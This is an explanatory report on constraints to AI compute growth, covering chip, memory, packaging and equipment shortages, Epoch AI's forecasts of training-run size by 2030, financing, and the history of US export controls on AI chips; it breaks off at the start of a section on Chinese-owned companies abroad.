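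AI companies can afford to outbid phone makers for wafers. A $20,000 wafer yields dozens of AI dies, so each die costs several hundred dollars, while an H100 sold for about $30,000. Doubling the wafer price would add only a few per cent of the chip's selling price to the cost of making it. But TSMC decides who gets wafers and doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. Chiam and colleagues report that in 2026 TSMC gave AI customers priority over consumer electronics.

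The memory shortage may free some logic wafers for AI chips. Higher memory prices make phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and phone makers need fewer processors. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. The Rubin figure is equivalent to only six or seven chips per wafer, so it may also allow for the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system. The extra chips would still need HBM and packaging.

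### Why each component is hard to expand

#### Packaging

TSMC cuts the silicon layer for each CoWoS package from a 300-millimetre wafer, so fewer packages fit on each wafer as they get bigger. The wafer's area, about 70,700 square millimetres, is enough for about 15 packages of TSMC's largest current size, 5.5 reticles, but for fewer than six of the 14-reticle packages planned for 2028. The real numbers are lower because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. If packages keep growing, TSMC could process 40% more wafers in a year but finish less than 40% more packages.

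TSMC is working on a version called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels, which waste less space. Wei said in July that the company's cheaper alternative to CoWoS would be ready for production in about a year. Finished packages also need testing. Some new products take longer to test, and Wei said testing machines had become scarce as well.

#### HBM

HBM is made of DRAM, the same kind of memory that PCs and phones use. A manufacturer stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies and connects them with vertical wires that pass through the silicon. The wires take up space on every die, and a single fault can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 89% of 12-layer stacks.

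HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which came into use in 2026, and to rise again with the next generation. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026 but takes about 22% of the wafer area.

This ratio also limits how much HBM output would rise if memory makers switched production from consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if sales of those devices fell by 25%, the memory saved would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits. But the same wafers would produce only a third as many bits of HBM, or about a quarter of that demand. They thought a fall of 10–15% was more likely and that memory makers had already planned for it.

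Each new generation of AI chips also needs more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than Nvidia's original Blackwell chips, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia wants faster HBM4 as well, and manufacturers struggle to make enough stacks that reach the required speed. Ordinary DRAM has risen so much in price that by early 2026 it was about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, so memory makers had less reason to switch wafers to HBM unless AI companies paid more.

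#### Logic

A chip factory needs a cleanroom, a very large space with almost no dust in the air, before it can install machines. TSMC had run out of spare cleanroom space for 3 nm production by early 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for another two years. In the meantime, TSMC has converted 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and moved some production steps to other factories.

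TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target. It has now made an exception for 3 nm and is adding four factories. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei gave these dates for the start of mass production:

| New 3 nm factory | Mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
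| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Wei also expects TSMC's annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. That will help AI companies whose next designs use 2 nm, but phone makers are moving to the same node.

### The shortage in late 2026

In July, an analyst suggested that demand for TSMC's 3 nm and newer nodes was 30–50% above supply. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". The gap was still large in October, and Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

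TSMC has given plans for factories but no figures for its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2027 and 2028. Its 2026 investment budget is $60–64 billion, of which 10–20%, or about $6–13 billion, goes to packaging, testing, mask making and smaller items. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected, on average, that the total budget would reach $75 billion in 2027. TSMC is also building 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years, some for packaging and some for wafers.

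SK hynix said on 28 October that it had signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including sales still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, and customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects the shortage to continue through 2030. Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), compared with 59% for TSMC.

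The companies making these statements benefit when investors expect a long shortage. Requests can also overstate real demand, because a buyer who fears going short may ask two suppliers for the same memory. Wei made a similar point in July, when he said that he believed what each of his customers told him about its needs but that the total was not accurate.

Other evidence suggests that the HBM shortage is real. SK hynix's contracts include deposits, so customers lose money if they don't buy. Some customers are also switching from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks. Press reports name Nvidia as one of them, but SK hynix has not confirmed this. Twenty-four DRAM dies make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer ones, so shorter stacks let a designer build more chips with less memory in each. Designers would be unlikely to accept this tradeoff if they could get enough HBM.

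SK hynix's M15X memory factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company will build the shells of later factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This protects it from a glut but could make supply slower to catch up if demand keeps growing.

#### Equipment

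Logic and memory makers both depend on ASML's lithography machines. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Both increases together would put capacity 69% above its 2026 level. The company now says this will not fully meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to add more (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers want to place orders for as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

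TSMC's account of its equipment supply has varied. In June, Wei said that machines for advanced chips were in short supply because their makers could not get enough parts (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, the company said it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In October, it acknowledged that equipment was tight but said it had prepared with suppliers well in advance. These statements may be compatible, since a company that orders early can get its machines on time during a shortage. But they suggest that TSMC could not easily expand much faster than it plans to.

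Two widely repeated figures, a possible rise of up to 20% in TSMC's CoWoS prices and equipment delivery times of eight months, are supply-chain rumours. Both appear in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The research firm TrendForce reported the possible price rise, citing unnamed supply-chain sources and local media, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

### Dependence on Taiwan and a few companies

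TSMC has about 90% (plausibly 85–95%) of the world's capacity for 5 nm and newer logic. It also does most of the advanced packaging, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. An earthquake, blockade or long power cut there could stop logic production and packaging at once. Dies that TSMC had already finished would cover at most about ten weeks of chip shipments, and only if another company could package them.

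TSMC's expansion will not quickly reduce its reliance on Taiwan. The company plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. It told investors in January 2026 that Taiwan would remain its main production base and that electricity supply there was its first concern, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Other parts of the supply chain are just as concentrated. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two of the three HBM makers, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Less advanced parts can also delay a data centre. Wei said in July that power-management chips were in short supply, although factories make them on decades-old nodes.

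### How much the alternatives could add

Packaging has the most usable alternatives. Intel's method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges in the base of the package where two dies meet, so it doesn't need a silicon layer under the whole package. Amazon and Google have begun to adopt it for some of their chips. Wei said he welcomed the competition, because customers who can get packaging elsewhere will buy more of TSMC's wafers. Specialist packaging companies can also do some of the work. Nvidia used one of them, Amkor, to package H200 chips for China, and TSMC's packaging partners were expanding in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It is unclear how many extra packages these alternatives add, but CoWoS was still in short supply in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

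TSMC's competitors have little capacity for making advanced logic chips. If TSMC has 90% of the total, Samsung, Intel and everyone else have about 10% between them, so doubling their output would raise the world total by only a tenth. Samsung has some business from Nvidia and has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla is also having TSMC prepare to make them. Customers can't move a design to another manufacturer without redoing much of the work. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to go from learning a new technology to producing in volume.

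TSMC's own US factories add capacity and make chip supply less vulnerable to a disaster in Taiwan. In July 2026, the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. The latest $100 billion will pay for about four factories, possibly more, including some for packaging, but TSMC has given no firm schedule. It is also considering Texas and is discussing Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any factory it shared. Among the new US factories, only the second one in Arizona has a firm date for 3 nm production, so US plants will do little to relieve the shortage before late 2027.

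## How large could training runs be by 2030?

A training run of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, will probably be technically possible by 2030. Epoch AI made this estimate in August 2024 and expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. AI companies have since found power faster than Epoch expected, and chips now look like the tighter limit. The largest actual run may still be several times smaller, because developers use most of their compute for experiments and for serving users.

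Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be feasible by 2030, but did not address whether anyone would pay for it. The largest runs in mid-2024 used about 5e25 FLOP. If that grew fourfold a year for six more years, it would reach about 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI tested whether any of four physical limits would stop the trend before then.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
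|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | A minimum time for each training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

### How Epoch AI derived the limits

#### Power

The central estimate for power takes three steps:

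1. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of it and put 80% of its share into one run. That is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

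A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 6 GW if chips become more efficient and runs get longer, so 8 GW would allow about 2.7e29 FLOP. The power estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW because the growth rates and shares are uncertain.

Epoch AI did not expect any single site to have 8 GW, so the company would have to train one model at several sites. Each site would process part of each batch (the tokens a model reads between parameter updates), and the sites would then combine their results. Distance is a minor problem. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update needs two trips, so 240 million updates would still be possible in 300 days.

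The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending the results through a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds per update and limit the run to 3e28 FLOP. Using many switches on each link, and faster ones by 2030, would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

New power plants are affordable. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. But a new transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and new plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts already forecast.

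#### Chips

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 290 days at 16-bit precision or 145 days at 8-bit.

Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100%, as packaging and HBM capacity had, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last year's. It added up the chips made by 2030 and assumed that one developer would get 10–40% of them and use about a fifth of that share to run existing models. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. If TSMC made only AI chips on its 5 nm and newer nodes, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

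#### Data

The data limit rests on the Chinchilla rule, a scaling law from DeepMind, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting that ratio into the formula for training compute gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, so web text would not be enough without repetition.

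Images and video could fill the gap. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add about 440 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. For the top of its range, Epoch AI started with six quadrillion tokens of text, images and video. It assumed that this supply would double by 2030, that 80% would be discarded as poor quality, and that developers would train a model on the rest ten times, which gives over 20 quadrillion tokens.

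Data is the least certain of the four limits because it is unclear how much a model would learn about reasoning from video. Epoch AI left out text written by AI models. It estimated that generating enough good text would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total.

#### Latency

A training run contains a long chain of steps that more chips cannot shorten. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each update starts from the parameters the previous update produced. Developers can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the update very little.

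On an A100, one matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among eight chips takes another 9.2. A layer needs four multiplications in sequence, and each batch passes through it once forwards and once backwards. The minimum is therefore 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds per layer for each batch.

Epoch AI rounded the minimum time per layer up to 120 microseconds and calculated that the largest run that would fit into nine months was 6e31 FLOP, for a model with 700 trillion parameters trained on 14 quadrillion tokens. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that run needs 233 million updates, which leaves a tenth of a second for each, or enough time for about 850 layers. Splitting each multiplication among 2,000 chips requires 16 eight-chip servers to exchange results every time, which raises the minimum to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit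 to 7e30 FLOP. Larger models can probably use larger batches, which raises the limit again. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's final range, 3e30 FLOP, is 15 times the size of the run it forecast.

### How the forecast has held up

Chip output has grown about as fast as expected. Epoch AI's assumptions about the number and speed of chips imply that annual sales of computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. They have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

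The power needed for AI has grown much faster than expected. The 2024 study counted 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023, and its central estimate implied about 6.5 GW two years later. By January 2026 the AI chips sold worldwide needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and data centres draw roughly twice as much power as their chips alone. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, which suggests about 15 GW there, although some of those chips had not yet been installed. If power use doubles each year, as the growth in chip sales and efficiency roughly implies, the United States will reach 30 GW in 2027, a level forecast for 2030.

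Single sites have grown quickly too. The Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, already has about 1.1 GW, within the range expected for 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s. It could perform 7e28 FLOP in nine months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation.

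Chip supply has therefore probably replaced power as the tightest limit, with memory, packaging and 3 nm logic all short in late 2026. The 2024 study anticipated this possibility, describing power as easier to expand because many companies can build power plants, while only a few can make advanced chips. Finished data-centre buildings are also scarce. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

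Training runs are harder to check. Fourfold annual growth from mid-2024 would give about 1.3e27 FLOP by December 2026. The largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used an estimated 5e26 FLOP, but the largest secret run probably used between 1e27 and 3e27. From that range, the largest run would have to grow 2.9-fold to 3.8-fold a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

### When leading developers run out of chips to take over

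OpenAI has increased its compute about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total AI compute has grown, by using a growing share of the world's AI chips. That share cannot grow indefinitely, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the largest developers could exhaust this source of growth within a few years.

In a hypothetical example, a developer starts with 10 of the world's 100 units of compute. The world's total triples each year while the developer's compute quadruples, so the developer's share grows by a third each year.

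| Year | World | Developer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| 2 | 900 | 160 | 18% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 640 | 24% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 2,560 | 32% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 10,240 | 42% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 40,960 | 56% |

The developer's share of the world's compute passes 50% after about 5.6 years. If competitors and other users keep the other half, the developer's compute can then grow only threefold a year, as fast as the world's total. The date depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the developer would reach 50% in 3.4 years.

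Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, at the same growth rates, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Their shares are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold were running. The figures also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the two developers' models.

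Once the largest developers can no longer take over chips from others, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

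The argument concerns a developer's total compute. The largest training run could grow faster than that total for a while if the developer gave it a larger share and ran fewer experiments. In 2024, final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute.

### Money

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Jensen Huang has put the cost as high as $50 billion, The Information reports. At those prices, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost $230–300 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend two to three times that in 2026. Their forecasts total $720–740 billion, and they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

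Companies increasingly have to borrow to keep this up. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Information's article argues that capital has become the main bottleneck, though it accompanies a panel of executives from cloud companies that are raising money.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the rest, which also ranks behind it for repayment. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres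 at five sites, with Google covering part of the risk.

Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so they were willing to bet on growth. But Broadcom and Google sell the hardware, so they would lose money at the same time as the lenders if demand for AI fell. This is also only one deal, and it succeeded while the market was rising, so it is limited evidence of how such deals would fare in a downturn.

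On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day drop since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The Next Web reported that it lost another 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters wrote that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. None of the four large companies had cut its 2026 plans for lack of money by the end of October, but lower share prices make it more expensive to raise funds for later years.

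OpenAI depends on such funding. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, three times the figure a year before. Fortune reported about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed from two months earlier. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would use up roughly all of that revenue.

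A rough calculation shows how much a spending slowdown would matter. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 13 million of them that year, and sales of 33 million in 2026 would fit the recent trend. The table extends these figures to the end of 2029 at three growth rates. It assumes a developer that has 11% of the world's chips, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, and uses half of them for research and development. The last column is a tenth of the developer's research and development compute for a year, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

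| Yearly growth in computing power sold | World's chips | Developer's research chips | Final run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (trend since 2024) | 870 million | 47 million | 1.2e29 |
| 1.9× (bottom of Epoch AI's 2024 range) | 450 million | 25 million | 6e28 |
| 1.4× (spending stops growing) | 260 million | 14 million | 3.5e28 |

Even if spending stopped growing, the developer's research chips could perform 2e29 FLOP in about seven months. That run would use 57% of a year's research compute, compared with 17% on the current trend. The calculation ignores worn-out chips and installation delays, which would make the runs smaller, and any increase in the developer's share, which would make them larger. The same method applied to OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 gives 2.2e27 FLOP, which is within the range estimated for the largest run of late 2026.

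### Local opposition

Companies also need permission to build data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten US states on 3 November 2026. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A company facing a local ban can still build in another county, and these votes covered a small part of the country. Bans matter more where a site already has a large grid connection, because replacing one can take years. Utilities can also object. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

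Opposition could also push construction abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than any data centre has today. Developers can more easily work around a refusal in one place if they train across several sites, but widespread refusals would slow the growth in power supply that the forecast depends on.

### Higher and lower forecasts

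Epoch AI's follow-up study, *AI in 2030*, concluded that growth would probably continue until 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about power. He expects the United States to add 20 GW a year through gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. The 2024 study allowed about 8 GW a year for all data centres, because it relied on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts. If AI took all of Patel's 20 GW from 2026 on, it would have about 95 GW by 2030. A developer using 26% of that could support a training run of about 8e29 FLOP, four times Epoch AI's answer. But Patel expects logic and memory to be the limits by then, so he might not predict a run that large.

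If the recent trend of fivefold annual growth continued from Grok 4, the largest training run would reach about 3e30 FLOP by the end of 2030, above the top of the range for power. This projection assumes that none of the limits slows growth.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more pessimistic, because larger clusters take longer to build. It notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that data centres ten times larger usually take years. Its example was Meta's Hyperion, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to become the largest data centre in January 2028. If Meta keeps to that schedule, lead times will have grown less than the paper assumed.

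*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that the speed of the largest training systems grew 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, and predicts slower growth after 2028. It differs from Epoch AI's 2024 study mainly in treating money as a limit. If the largest run grows 3.55-fold a year from 2e27 FLOP until the end of 2028, and budgets then stop growing while performance per dollar improves only 1.4-fold a year, it would reach about 5e28 FLOP by the end of 2030. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

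## What do the US export controls on AI chips forbid?

The United States requires a licence to export its fastest AI chips to China. Since January 2026 it has considered applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, but it still normally refuses those for the faster Blackwell chips. A November 2026 rule extended the controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and cut off most Chinese chip designers from TSMC's advanced factories. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

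### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, which it describes by technical measurements instead of brand names. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090.

An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination, and BIS judges each application under a policy published in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses almost every request, so the licence requirement can work as a ban. Case-by-case review may only delay an export, because BIS can approve the application, sometimes with conditions.

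China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The chip rules apply equally to the whole group and Macau, but China is by far the largest buyer of AI chips among them. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei, and suppliers need a licence to sell them even many ordinary goods.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip could reach China without entering the United States. US law still covers such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or machines. Every leading chip factory uses US machines. A foreign company that breaks the rule risks penalties and the loss of access to US technology.

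| Export | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China | Licence needed, case-by-case review with conditions |
| HBM sold separately to China | Licence needed |
| Restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country | Licence needed |
| Restricted chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence needed unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States |
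| Restricted chips for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| Chips of 16 nm or finer that TSMC makes for Chinese designers | Licence needed in most cases |

### The speed tests of 2022 and 2023

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted a chip only if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered because slow links leave chips idle during a large training run.

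Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China. They did arithmetic as fast as the originals, but Nvidia reduced the speed of their chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes per second, so the export control did not cover them.

BIS removed the bandwidth condition a year later, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure became total processing performance (TPP):

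TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it gives 1,979 × 8, which is almost the same, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another format. The threshold stayed at 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Restricted in October 2022 | Restricted in October 2023 |
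|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

A limit on TPP alone would leave a gap, because a buyer could get the same total speed from a larger number of small chips that each fall below 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure:

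performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the main control if its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die the size of the H100's would have about that density, so a small chip gets no advantage from its size. BIS also set up a lower tier, where exporters must notify it before shipping. This tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

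Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, which is 1% below the first limit of the lower tier. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with many of the arithmetic units switched off, so its density is 2.9, which is 9% below the second limit.

The 2023 rule left memory bandwidth out of the calculation. Running a trained model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for some of this work, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15% as high.

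In 2023, BIS also began requiring licences for chip exports to several dozen other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It did this to make it harder for chips to reach China through a third country.

### High-bandwidth memory and the worldwide licensing rule

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies had been buying to build their own AI chips. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), also covers chipmaking machines and foreign-made goods. The rule restricts HBM if its bandwidth divided by the area of the stack exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, delivers about 820 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres,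 which is more than three times the limit.

The HBM limit applies to memory sold separately. BIS judges a finished AI chip by its processor, so the rule did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20 with its memory attached.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close partners of the United States would have had easy access, while China and the other embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, every other country, including both India and the Solomon Islands, would have had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At the H100's TPP, that is about 50,000 H100s over three years.

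The rule also controlled the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, a threshold Grok 4 would have exceeded by a factor of five. Few other export rules have used training compute as a threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US law, since Huawei might have had them made with US technology without a licence. The replacement rule took another 18 months.

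### From the H20 ban to the H200 conditions

The H20 remained below every published threshold, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. BIS can impose such a requirement on one company without changing the general rules. Nvidia recorded a loss of about $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

The government reversed this decision in July and said it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so the reversal did not restore Nvidia's earlier sales.

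A larger change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Eligible for case-by-case review |
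|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

*BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless, 2026) names the H200 and MI325X as the chips that the rule made eligible for possible export to China. Chips still need a licence if their total processing performance is 4,800 or more, but those between that threshold and the new, much higher limits have a chance of getting one.

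An exporter has to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register lists:

- **US supply.** The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from equally advanced chips meant for them.
- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may total at most half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer has to screen its own users, so that a banned organisation can't use the chips remotely.
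- **Testing.** A laboratory has to check the chips before they leave the United States.

The volume limit applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Sales of newer chips would not raise that limit, so it would stop growing once US customers stopped buying the H200.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory must be in the United States and free of Chinese control, though it can test a sample from each batch. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, which exposes them to a 25% import tariff that the government introduced alongside the rule for chips in this performance range. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule and the tariff as parallel measures. The tariff gives the government a share of each sale, as the 15% agreement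 on the H20 was meant to do.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

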